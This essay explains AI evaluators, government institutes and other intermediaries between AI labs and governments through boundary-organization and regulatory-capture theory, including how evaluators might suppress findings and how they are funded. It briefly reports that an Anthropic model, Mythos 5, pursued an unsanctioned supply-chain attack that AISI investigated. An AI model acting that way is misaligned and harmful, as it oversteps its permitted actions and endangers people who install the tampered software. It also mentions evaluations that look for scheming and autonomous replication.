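# Boundary organizations between AI labs and the state, and how they can be captured

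## What is a boundary organization, and which ones stand between AI labs and the state?

A boundary organization works between two communities, involves people from both and is accountable to each. The term comes from research on science and environmental policy, where officials needed scientists' findings, scientists needed public money, and both had reasons to keep the other at a distance. A similar gap now exists between governments and the frontier labs, the few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that develop the most capable AI models.

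A government deciding whether to restrict a new model must know what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The company that built the model holds most of the evidence. Officials seldom have the staff or access to find out for themselves, and they have good reason not to take the company's word. Outsiders discount what the company reports about its own product, but the company does not want to hand its trade secrets to a ministry. Both sides therefore rely on intermediaries, meaning any bodies that carry information or judgments between labs and government. These include charities that test models, government institutes, research centers, think tanks and consultancies. How far anyone should trust an intermediary depends a good deal on whom it answers to, and the theory of boundary organizations is largely about that.

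### Boundary-work and boundary objects

The oldest part of the theory is about how people separate science from everything else. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else does, such as falsifiability, which Karl Popper proposed. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by it. He found that they credit science with whichever qualities suit the dispute at hand, and he called this boundary-work. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when his rival was the Church, but as pure theory when his rivals were engineers, who could point to steam engines and telegraphs.

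Gieryn's last case is the closest to AI. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that open publication was helping the Soviet military, and a National Academy of Sciences panel, with members from science, industry and government, studied the question. The panel argued against controls by separating basic university research from technology and blaming the leaks on equipment sales and espionage. But when it argued for more funding, it blurred that separation and described basic research as the foundation of American technological leadership. Science is both pure and applied, so Gieryn did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but the panel's members had a stake in where the line was drawn. The same is true of a lab that calls a release decision a technical matter for its own safety team, or an evaluator who claims only to measure and to leave policy to others.

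If the line moves with people's interests, it is a little puzzling that the two sides cooperate at all. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) offers an answer from the early records of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories about how environments shape species. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a collection of Californian animals for posterity and had little interest in the theories. Amateur collectors enjoyed the camping trips, and trappers wanted money. These people never agreed on what the museum was for. Grinnell gave the collectors a form to fill in and strict instructions for preserving and labeling animals, without explaining the reasons. One person could then value a tagged specimen as a trophy of conservation while another used it as data.

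Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to use in its own way but firm enough for everyone to recognize as the same thing. They described four kinds. A repository, such as a museum or library, lets people borrow what they need without discussing their purposes. An ideal type, such as the concept of a species, works because it is somewhat vague. Objects with coincident boundaries have the same outline but different contents. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. A standardized form makes reports from scattered places comparable.

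*Vision Checklist* (2022) treats the model card, a short standard document on what an AI model does and how it performed in tests, as a boundary object through which designers, deployers and regulators can establish commitments. It also notes that the card leaves open who finally decides whether a given error is acceptable. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) applies the idea to testing whether AI systems comply with regulation, and stresses that people must work continually to keep a shared document's meaning stable on both sides.

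That work can fail without anyone noticing. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) describes "counterfeit boundary objects", terms that each side wrongly believes the other understands the same way, and identifies them in the psychological vocabulary of AI governance. An engineer may use "deception" for a measured pattern in a model's outputs, while a legislator takes it to mean an intention to mislead. The collectors and biologists in Berkeley could accept different readings because they knew the readings differed, but the engineer and legislator don't know they have a difference to negotiate.

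### Guston's three criteria

Boundary objects work only while both sides go along with them. A patent lets a scientist establish priority and lets a politician count the output of research, but only if scientists bother to file patents and politicians accept the count. This example comes from Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, where the political scientist David Guston proposed that an organization could supply the missing stability. Such an organization meets three criteria:

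- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to make and use boundary objects.
- People from both sides take part in its work, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It has distinct lines of accountability to each side.

In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, Guston (2001) worried that letting the line between science and politics shift too freely can lead to the politicization of science or the "scientification" of politics, meaning that one side unthinkingly copies the other's norms. An organization tied to both sides should be less likely to drift toward either.

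County farm advisers on the US High Plains are perhaps the clearest example in the workshop report. The state's agricultural university employs the adviser, but an elected county committee helps set the adviser's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing. The adviser takes farmers' questions to the scientists and turns general findings into advice for particular fields. Products shared by the farmers and scientists include computer models of the region's shrinking aquifer, which depend on farmers for local data and relevant questions and on scientists for technical credibility.

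The accountability criterion borrows from the economics of delegation, in which a principal has money or authority but lacks the skill to do a job, so an agent does it on the principal's behalf. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes two standard problems. Before hiring, the principal cannot easily tell which candidate is competent (adverse selection). Afterwards, the principal cannot easily see whether the agent is really trying (moral hazard). Contracts, monitoring and competition among agents help. Boundary organizations normally have several principals, which tends to favor the agent. Braun and Guston add that principals can cheat too, by not delivering what they promised. A lab would be doing this if it promised an evaluator deep access and then supplied a few days with a restricted model.

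### What makes a finding usable

Even a well-designed intermediary can produce reports that nobody uses. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) compared water management, climate forecasting, farm research and fisheries, and concluded that information needs three qualities before people will act on it. Information is salient if it bears on a decision somebody faces and arrives in time, credible if it looks technically adequate, and legitimate if the people concerned regard the process behind it as fair and attentive to their interests.

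Different audiences can judge these qualities differently. A geological survey's study of an aquifer may satisfy state officials because geologists have reviewed it, while local landowners dismiss it because the geologists do not know their land. Each quality also seems to have a minimum level, below which strength in the others does not help. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions they were not asking. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved. Cash and colleagues say the minimum varies with the issue and over time, but they do not specify where it lies.

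Raising one quality often lowers another. Suppose an evaluator has three weeks with an unreleased model and must report whether it could break into a company's network without human help. To make the report salient, the evaluator asks officials which attacks worry them, takes the lab's advice on getting the best performance out of the model, and finishes before the launch. The report is then less credible, because three weeks allow few repeat runs and the lab's own staff helped choose the conditions. If the evaluator instead takes three months, keeps the lab and the ministry out of the design, and brings in outside reviewers, the evidence is better, but the public will have been using the model for more than two months by the time the report is finished. Rival labs and civil society groups could join the design to make it fairer, but they would also slow it down, let more people learn the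 attack methods, and perhaps shift the question away from the one the ministry asked.

Wider participation sometimes involves no trade-off. On the High Plains, it made the aquifer models both fairer and better, because local people contributed local data. An engineer from the lab might similarly notice that a test is broken. Cash and colleagues offer no formula for the balance, and their evidence is a set of case studies, so the trade-offs are best read as recurring patterns, not laws.

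The tension between salience and credibility is especially strong for AI tests, because officials would like a yes-or-no answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models, judged in October 2024 that the science was not mature enough for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A credible report could describe what testers found under stated conditions, but it would not settle whether a minister should allow the release.

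### An industry as principal

Guston's theory is hard to apply to AI mainly because it was about science and politics, whereas one of the principals between the labs and the state is an industry with a financial stake in the findings. Scientists who act as principals mostly judge whether the work is technically good. Many lab scientists care about that too, but a lab's managers and investors also care what the result is, since a finding of dangerous capability can delay a product. The lab is also the subject of the test and controls the access needed to run it.

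This undermines the theory's measure of success. According to Guston and colleagues, a boundary organization succeeds by pleasing both sets of principals, and the balance between their interests protects everyone else. But a bland report could please both a lab that wants to launch and a ministry that wants investment, and leave the public worse off. A captured organization, meaning one that someone has steered away from the public interest toward a party it depends on or oversees, might look successful to the people inside it.

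The theory does not rule industry out. One of the workshop's five cases was the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry funded equally. A closer model for AI may be the relationship Braun and Guston describe between governments, research councils and scientists. Governments created the councils to distribute research money, which the councils could not do without scientists' knowledge and cooperation. After the Second World War, scientific interests seemed to capture the councils, and by 2003 Braun and Guston saw political interests increasingly doing so. The councils did best when they could balance the two, which required considerable independence from both. An AI evaluator seems to depend on a lab in much the same way as the councils depended on scientists, but with larger commercial interests at stake.

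### The intermediaries in AI

The organizations now working between AI labs and governments fall roughly into five types. The table sorts them by their usual arrangements, but individual organizations depart from these.

| Type | Answers to | Produces | Guston's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation nonprofits, such as METR | Their boards and donors; labs, through access agreements | Capability tests, reviews of labs' safety claims | Shared products and participation; little formal accountability to government |
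| Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Ministers or a parent department | Model tests, incident investigations, testing tools, guidance | Shared products and participation; little formal accountability to labs |
| Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), privately run US bodies with a long-term tie to an agency | The sponsoring agency, by contract | Technical studies and advice | Shared products in some cases; accountability to government only |
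| Think tanks | Their boards, donors and clients | Policy papers, briefings, proposals for rules | Participation in some cases; formal accountability to either side varies and is often absent |
| Commercial assessors | The paying client, often the lab | Audits, security tests, certificates | Shared products; accountability to the lab, and to government only where a law or license adds it |

No row in the table strictly meets all three criteria. Evaluation nonprofits come fairly close. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes specialists that have emerged because different AI risks need different expertise. They include METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models can replicate autonomously, and Apollo Research, a London start-up that looks for deceptive and scheming behavior. Both labs and officials can use such work. But an official who dislikes a nonprofit's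 report can usually only ignore it, whereas a High Plains county committee could seek the adviser's dismissal. Commercial assessors also lack this accountability to the state. Proposed independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government would license or recognize to check AI companies against set standards, would have it.

The government institutes are the most doubtful case, because they belong to one of the two sides they are meant to stand between. Their work does resemble boundary objects. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people then install. A lab can use such an analysis to change how it trains models, and a ministry can use it as evidence about oversight. But the institutes are more accountable to the state than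 to labs, even though they are not regulators. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* defines them as state-backed bodies without direct regulatory power, and CEPA notes that the British one cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. A government can rename and redirect its institute, as the United States did in 2025 when it turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI, whereas a lab can only stop cooperating.

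This lopsidedness may help. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that government status probably made it easier to negotiate access to leading models, since companies that refused could expect tougher enforcement later. It may also have given the institutes access to sensitive information from other agencies and kept their agendas closer to the public interest than an industry-led body's would have been, which could reduce the risk of capture by interest groups. These are cautious judgments about institutes that were then about a year old at most, and they do not address the risk that a government will misuse its own institute. It seems more accurate to call such an institute a state agency that does boundary-work than a boundary organization.

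### Does the concept fit everything?

Someone could object that this sorting is pointless because researchers apply the label so loosely that almost anything qualifies. The December 1999 workshop at which Guston presented his criteria applied it to farm advisers, a climate forecasting institute and a UN negotiating body. It also considered Sea Grant, a US coastal research program that nobody had designed as a boundary organization. The organizers described the workshop as a plausibility probe and did not claim to have tested whether such bodies improve the flow of knowledge. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* makes a related argument in international relations, that boundary metaphors fit poorly with how scientists, officials and stakeholders interact in and around international organizations, and that politicization of science is more likely than the reverse.

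A second complaint is that the concept is static. It assumes two separate, fixed worlds with a line between them, when the worlds are mixed and the line keeps moving. Clark Miller made this argument at the workshop, and his alternative, "hybrid management", is the most useful reply to both complaints. Miller would have researchers ask what an organization does, whatever its label. His example was the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which serves the UN climate convention. Its members were supposed to provide expert advice, but they behaved more like a legislative subcommittee. They solicited advice from others, judged its value, and settled who should decide what.

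Miller broke this work into functions that also apply fairly well to AI. Hybridization means making standards that combine facts and values, such as rules for counting greenhouse gases. A threshold at which a model counts as dangerous is another example, since it needs both a measurement and a view about how much harm is tolerable. Deconstruction exposes the hidden assumptions in a technical claim. The climate body's consensus rule helped with this because any country could hold up an issue and even lone skeptics got a hearing. Demarcation assigns each choice to someone. The evaluator might set the test, for example, and the minister the acceptable risk. The last function, warranting credibility, means finding procedures that several audiences will accept. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, including Guston, 2010) also divides up the work. It identifies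 six kinds of boundary work in research programs on tropical forests, which varied with the number of knowledge sources and with whether people wanted understanding, help with one decision, or support in a negotiation. The same test result might therefore need quite different handling for one lab's engineers than for two governments negotiating a treaty.

Miller thought his model should replace Guston's. For AI that would give up too much, because a list of functions does not show who can cut an evaluator's funding, withdraw its access or dismiss its director, which Guston's accountability criterion covers. But Miller also saw that the climate body had real power over how others produced knowledge and made decisions. An emphasis on accountability tends to hide such power, and writers on boundary organizations usually focus instead on how vulnerable these bodies are because they answer to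 two sides. An evaluator would have similar power if its tests became the accepted definition of a dangerous capability, since labs would train their models with those tests in mind and ministries would write the thresholds into their rules. Both would then have a reason to seek influence over the evaluator's conclusions.

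## What does it mean for such an organization to be captured?

Suppose an evaluator softens a report after a week of calls with a lab's engineers. The evaluator may have given in to pressure, or the engineers may have shown that a test was broken. Only giving in to pressure would be capture, and outsiders usually cannot tell which happened. Economists and lawyers developed the concept of capture by studying government regulators, so it needs some adjustment to fit a charity that tests AI models.

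### Why concentrated interests win

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulators normally side with industry. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and had treated such regulators as an aberration. Stigler argued that an industry with enough political power would seek regulation, because the state can do things for it that no company can do for itself, such as shutting out competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Industries often prefer this kind of help to money. Oil refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery, but limits on imported oil favored the existing ones. By Stigler's figures, the limits cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have helped the industry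 as much.

A policy that takes a few dollars from each household can bring a handful of companies a fortune. The companies can afford to campaign for it, while voters put up with it because understanding it would take more effort than those few dollars are worth. A legislator who refuses ten large industries makes ten determined opponents, and the voters who benefit hardly notice.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s American railroads wanted states to set low weight limits for trucks, their new competitors. Stigler found higher limits in states where farms had many trucks, rail journeys were long (so trucks threatened the railroads less) and roads were good. These three factors accounted for half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tried to predict when states began to license 11 occupations, from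 barbers to veterinarians, using each occupation's size and concentration in cities. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. Fifty years later an essay in ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article is now closely tied to the idea of capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

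The argument carries over to AI fairly directly, since a few labs stand to gain a lot from mild test reports while everyone shares the risk from a dangerous model. Stigler thought that blaming a transport commission for favoring the carriers made about as much sense as blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries. He advised reformers who wanted a different commission to stop rewarding commissioners for serving the carriers. This suggests asking who can reward or punish evaluators before asking about their integrity. But Stigler's industries wanted the state's power to coerce, which an evaluator does not have, and the most useful thing it can do for a lab is stay silent.

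### The supervisor who hides evidence

In a 1986 paper on collusion in organizations, the economist Jean Tirole described a hierarchy in which a supervisor watches a worker on behalf of a principal, but may agree with the worker to keep quiet. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper; final version 1991) applied this model to regulation, with a firm as the worker, an agency as the supervisor and Congress as the principal.

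In their model, the firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress, which pays the firm's costs, does not. An efficient firm can therefore pretend to be inefficient and keep some of the difference. The agency investigates the firm and, with some probability, finds proof of its true technology. Otherwise it finds nothing. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing. If the agency has learned that the firm is efficient, the firm has a good reason to pay it to stay silent.

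Firms usually influence an agency by means other than bribes. Laffont and Tirole list hopes of a later job, friendships, pressure through elected officials, and the industry's willingness to spare the agency public criticism. Because such favors are inefficient, they assume that each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the waste. A firm with $10 million at stake and a λ of 1 could give the agency at most $5 million worth of favors. Congress can keep the agency honest by offering it at least that much for proof, or by reducing what the firm stands to lose. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of collusion leads Congress to reduce the stakes, although this also weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs.

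In AI, the lab corresponds to the firm, the evaluator to the agency, and a ministry or the public to Congress. The analogy is loose because a ministry rarely sets an evaluator's pay, but an evaluator can hide evidence much as the agency can. Suppose an evaluator has a log of a model breaking into a test network, leaves it out, and reports that three weeks of testing were inconclusive. An honest evaluator that had run out of time would report much the same thing. A captured evaluator therefore doesn't have to forge anything, and its reports may not look suspicious.

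Laffont and Tirole also reached conclusions that are relevant to evaluators. An interest group has more power over the agency when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant than when it gains from informing Congress, because the agency can hide evidence for the group. When several groups pressure the agency, the harms may compound instead of cancelling out. The model assumes that Congress wants the best for society, which Laffont and Tirole called an oversimplification. It therefore leaves out the possibility that the government captures the agency.

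### An illustration: publish or stay silent

A small model in the spirit of Tirole's makes the evaluator's temptation easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An evaluator has found something that a lab would rather keep quiet, and five quantities matter:

- W, the value to the evaluator of continued access to the lab's models
- q, the probability that a critical report ends that access
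- R, what the evaluator gains by publishing, such as reputation
- p, the probability that somebody exposes a suppressed finding
- L, what that exposure would cost the evaluator

If the evaluator publishes, it gets R and keeps its access with probability 1 − q, which is worth R + (1 − q)W. If it stays silent, it keeps its access but risks exposure, which is worth W − pL. Publishing is at least as good as silence when

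R + pL ≥ qW.

Let W = 9, R = 1, p = 0.2 and L = 5. The left side is then 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance of losing access, the right side is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so the evaluator stays silent. If it thinks the chance is 5%, the right side is 0.45, so it publishes. Its decision changes when q, the chance of losing access, is about 22%.

This can happen without any threat from the lab, because q is what the evaluator believes, and a vague contract or a story about what happened to another evaluator could raise it. The terms on which labs grant access therefore matter a great deal. Even with q at 30%, the evaluator would publish if its access were worth less than about 6.7, perhaps because it could do useful work with other labs. It would also publish if the probability of exposure rose to 34%. Researchers have run field experiments to test whether auditors respond to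 incentives in this way.

Real evaluators can also soften a finding instead of reporting it fully or suppressing it. They can put it on page 40 of a report, or write that a model "may assist" an attacker when their notes support something stronger. Softening makes the lab less likely to retaliate and the evaluator less likely to be exposed, since it is hard to prove that someone chose a mild verb dishonestly. Evaluators are probably tempted to do this more often than to suppress a finding outright.

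The same inequality applies to other funders. If the evaluator depends on a government, W is the next contract or budget and q is the probability that ministers withdraw it. The unwelcome finding might be that a national champion's model is unsafe, or that a danger ministers have publicly warned about is small. For a donor who worries about AI catastrophe, it might be a reassuring result. If a grant is worth 20 and the chance of losing it is 12%, the right side is 2.4, enough to keep the evaluator quiet if the left side is still 2. The left side could well be lower, because few people look for an unpublished test in which nothing alarming happened.

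Answering to two parties can make the problem better or worse. Guston hoped that accountability to both sides would keep a boundary organization from drifting toward either. That works if the lab would punish publication and the ministry would punish silence, because the ministry's threat then gives the organization a reason to publish. If both would dislike the finding, both threats discourage publication. Suppose an evaluator expects to lose 2 by withholding a critical report. Publishing it carries a 15% chance of losing lab access worth 9 and a separate 10% chance of losing a government contract worth 8, for expected losses of 1.35 and 0.8. Each is less than 2, but together they come to 2.15, so the evaluator stays silent.

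### Capture without payment

The evaluator in this model knows that it is hiding something. The law professor James Kwak was more interested in officials who come to share an industry's outlook and feel no conflict about it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he asked why American bank regulators so often gave banks what they wanted in the years before the 2007–2008 crisis. In one case, a California customer sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the suit, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business because the state's rules were favorable. The Supreme Court ruled for the bank. In 2003 the same regulator received more than 2,700 letters about two proposals to override more state laws. Most letters other than form letters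 opposed them, but the regulator kept the core of both proposals.

Self-interest may explain some of this, but Kwak thought that the financial industry had also convinced regulators that deregulation was good for the public. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher social, economic or intellectual status, or people they know socially. An evaluator who admires a lab's researchers might believe their explanation of an odd test result more readily than the same explanation from a stranger. The inequality does not account for this, because someone who has accepted the lab's explanation does not think there is a finding to suppress, so a higher risk of exposure would make no difference.

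Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the difficult part of his paper was distinguishing it from ideology, meaning regulators who act on their own views about the world. Some readers liked the idea but asked how he could show that it happens. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak completely conceded the point. Regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and nobody collects data on, say, whose children go to school together.

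### What an accuser has to show

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's chapter, require a good deal of evidence for a claim of capture. In the slightly shortened definition that Kwak quotes, capture is a process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. An accuser must therefore state what the public interest required, show that decisions moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

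It is hard to say what the public interest in AI is. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. The public interest may be easier to define for a single evaluator than for a whole field of policy. If an evaluator has published a protocol that lists what it will test and which results it would find worrying, critics can check its reports against the protocol.

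Showing a shift is hard because hindsight is misleading. If a model causes harm after an evaluator raised no objection, the evaluator may have been captured, or it may have made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. Kwak makes the same point about the financial crisis, and adds that there were respectable arguments at the time for several of the regulators' decisions. For instance, exempting banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper.

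Intent is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture to apply to AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator suppresses a finding because it fears that the lab will cut off its access, though nobody at the lab has considered doing so. This would not be capture under the definition, even though the public is as badly informed as if the lab had made a threat. But it would seem to be capture if the lab had insisted on a contract that lets it cancel access at any time for any reason, and wanted that clause as leverage. Otherwise "self-censorship" is the more accurate word, and the remedy is to reassure the evaluator or change the contract, without accusing anyone of corruption.

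Kwak distinguishes strong capture, where the regulation itself harms the public, from weak capture, where it still does some good but less than it should. An evaluator that softens its reports is weakly captured if readers still learn something useful from them. It is strongly captured if a ministry sees its name on a report and stops checking for itself, so that the public would be safer with no evaluator at all.

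### A third party in the room

Keeping regulators and companies at a distance could reduce dependence on one powerful party, but it would also make cooperation harder. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, argues that regulators and companies that deal with each other repeatedly learn to cooperate, which often gets better results than constant litigation. But the same familiarity makes capture and corruption easier. Rotating an agency's staff would help against capture but would also destroy these working relationships.

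They proposed keeping the relationships and adding a third party, usually a public interest group, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. Any favor the regulator did for the company would then be visible to someone with a reason to object. In the illustration, a third party with access to the test results would raise p, the probability of exposure. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 brings the left side to 3, so the evaluator publishes even at a q of 30%.

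But companies can capture the third party too, and it may have an agenda of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the position contestable, so that if one group grew too close to the industry, a rival could expose it and compete to take its place.

This is harder to arrange in AI. An evaluator is often already the third party between a lab and a government, which immediately raises the question of who guards the evaluator. Giving another group all of its information would mean sharing the lab's secrets and perhaps working attack methods. Contestability also depends on who chooses the evaluator. If labs choose, competition could reward the most agreeable evaluator, which in the illustration means a higher q for everyone else. In Kwak's account, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator funded partly by fees from the institutions it supervised, seems to have tried to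 attract more of them by promising lax regulation. It also let one lender, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that it looked healthier than it was.

Wei and colleagues suggest public advocates and stronger watchdogs among their remedies for capture in AI policy. They also list the capture of private auditors and standards bodies as a separate channel of influence, and recommend funding these bodies from outside industry. That would reduce a lab's hold on an auditor, but the auditor would still depend on whoever funded it.

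### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues made one of the few attempts to find out how much of this is happening in AI. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each about US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks, four of whom worked in Europe. The team did not contact anyone then employed by a company that develops such models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most at the time.

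Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems policymakers discuss and how they frame them, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. Advocacy, such as lobbying legislators, came up in 13, and academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers, came up in ten. Interviewees mentioned companies' control over information in nine interviews and the status that Kwak wrote about in seven. Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler and much of the public debate about AI focused on strict rules that keep out competitors. But most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had, and add that some companies' accusations of capture seem self-serving.

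These numbers reflect the beliefs of well-placed people. They do not show that agenda-setting changed any decision, or that it does more damage than a channel only two people mentioned. The team found interviewees partly through its own contacts, and the table may have prompted them to mention channels they would not have raised themselves. Interviews are also more likely to reveal influence that many people can see. If a lab quietly made an evaluator fear losing its access, few people outside the two organizations would know.

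Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied capture through news reports. Seven researchers met weekly for more than ten months to collect examples, and the team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then tested the list on 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from articles that group members had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, though 11 of the Reuters stories contained none. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

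Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. Some disagreements were oversights, but others concerned what the categories meant. For example, one reader counted a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defense start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The team later limited that category to explicit threats and dropped the label from the partnership. Even with discussion, a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

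The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters stories. Lobbying that works quietly seldom makes the news, so the low Reuters figure is not evidence that lobbying is rare. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or breaking privacy law, can also occur without any change in regulation, so an instance of one falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss require. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not establish causes or effects on regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a recommendation that has to rest on the other research and reporting they cite. Their list of mechanisms is useful as a set of things to look for. Neither study was designed to examine evaluators, so evidence about them has to come from contracts, funding records and the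 evaluators' own reports.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

An evaluator that agrees with a lab may be right, so a single favorable report is very weak evidence for or against capture. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an honest evaluator would object to one release in five and a captured one to one in twenty. A favorable report is about 1.2 times as likely to come from the captured evaluator as from the honest one. Ten in a row are about 5.6 times as likely, which is a reason to look more closely. But this holds only if one release in five deserves an objection. If only one in twenty does, an honest evaluator would also object to one in twenty, and its record would look the same as the captured one's.

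Capture is easier to detect if the evaluator publishes, before testing begins, which results would lead it to object. If a model then produces one of those results and the evaluator changes its criteria, it should explain why to its readers. The change may be justified, since tests do turn out to be faulty, but a captured evaluator will tend to find faults only in tests that went badly for the lab.

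Changes between an evaluator's drafts and its final report can also be evidence of capture, but a milder final report is not enough to show it. A lab has much more reason to point out mistakes that make its model look dangerous than mistakes that make it look safe, so even an honest evaluator's reports will tend to get milder after the lab reviews them. The better test is whether the evaluator turns down some of the lab's requests, and whether the changes it accepts come with reasons that a third party could check.

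Comparisons between labs better isolate the effect of dependence. If an evaluator runs the same test on several companies' models, readers can check whether it describes similar scores more gently for companies that give it access or income. A second evaluator that wants nothing from the lab can repeat part of the work. To test for cultural capture, someone could show the evaluator's staff a technical argument without telling them whether it came from the lab or from one of its critics. If they find it more convincing when they know that the lab's researchers made it, the researchers' status is part of what persuades them.

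What happens after a critical report is perhaps the most direct evidence about q. An evaluator that has embarrassed a lab and still got access to its next model has less to fear than one that has never criticized the lab. The second evaluator may have had nothing to criticize, so its continued access shows little about how the lab would react to criticism. If the funder is a government, the evidence is whether it cuts the evaluator's budget after a finding that contradicts ministers. If the funder is a donor who fears catastrophe, the evidence is whether reassuring results come out as promptly and prominently as alarming ones.

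## Who funds the nonprofits that evaluate AI models?

METR takes no money from AI companies, so no lab can threaten to stop paying it. But it uses their models for free, and several other AI safety organizations depend on donations from a couple who invested in Anthropic. These arrangements drew heavy criticism in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees and named METR as an example of such an evaluator.

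### Donations

METR's first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the nonprofit behind the TED talks. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institution RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. On its website, METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's gifts.

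METR refuses gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, but its policy used to be looser. In an undated forum post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. People with lab salaries and shares could therefore have supplied almost half of METR's budget.

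Barnes also said that METR needs so much money because it competes with the labs for researchers who can follow the labs' increasingly complex safety arguments, and that its fundraising limits how many it can hire. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. At $15 million a year, the Audacious money would last little more than a year, so METR has to keep going back to donors. Having many donors makes it easier to lose any one of them, but METR's donor list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one or two donors provide most of the money.

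### Are free tokens money?

METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the chunks of text that AI models read and write, and labs charge customers by the token. Several labs have given METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models, and Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. When METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

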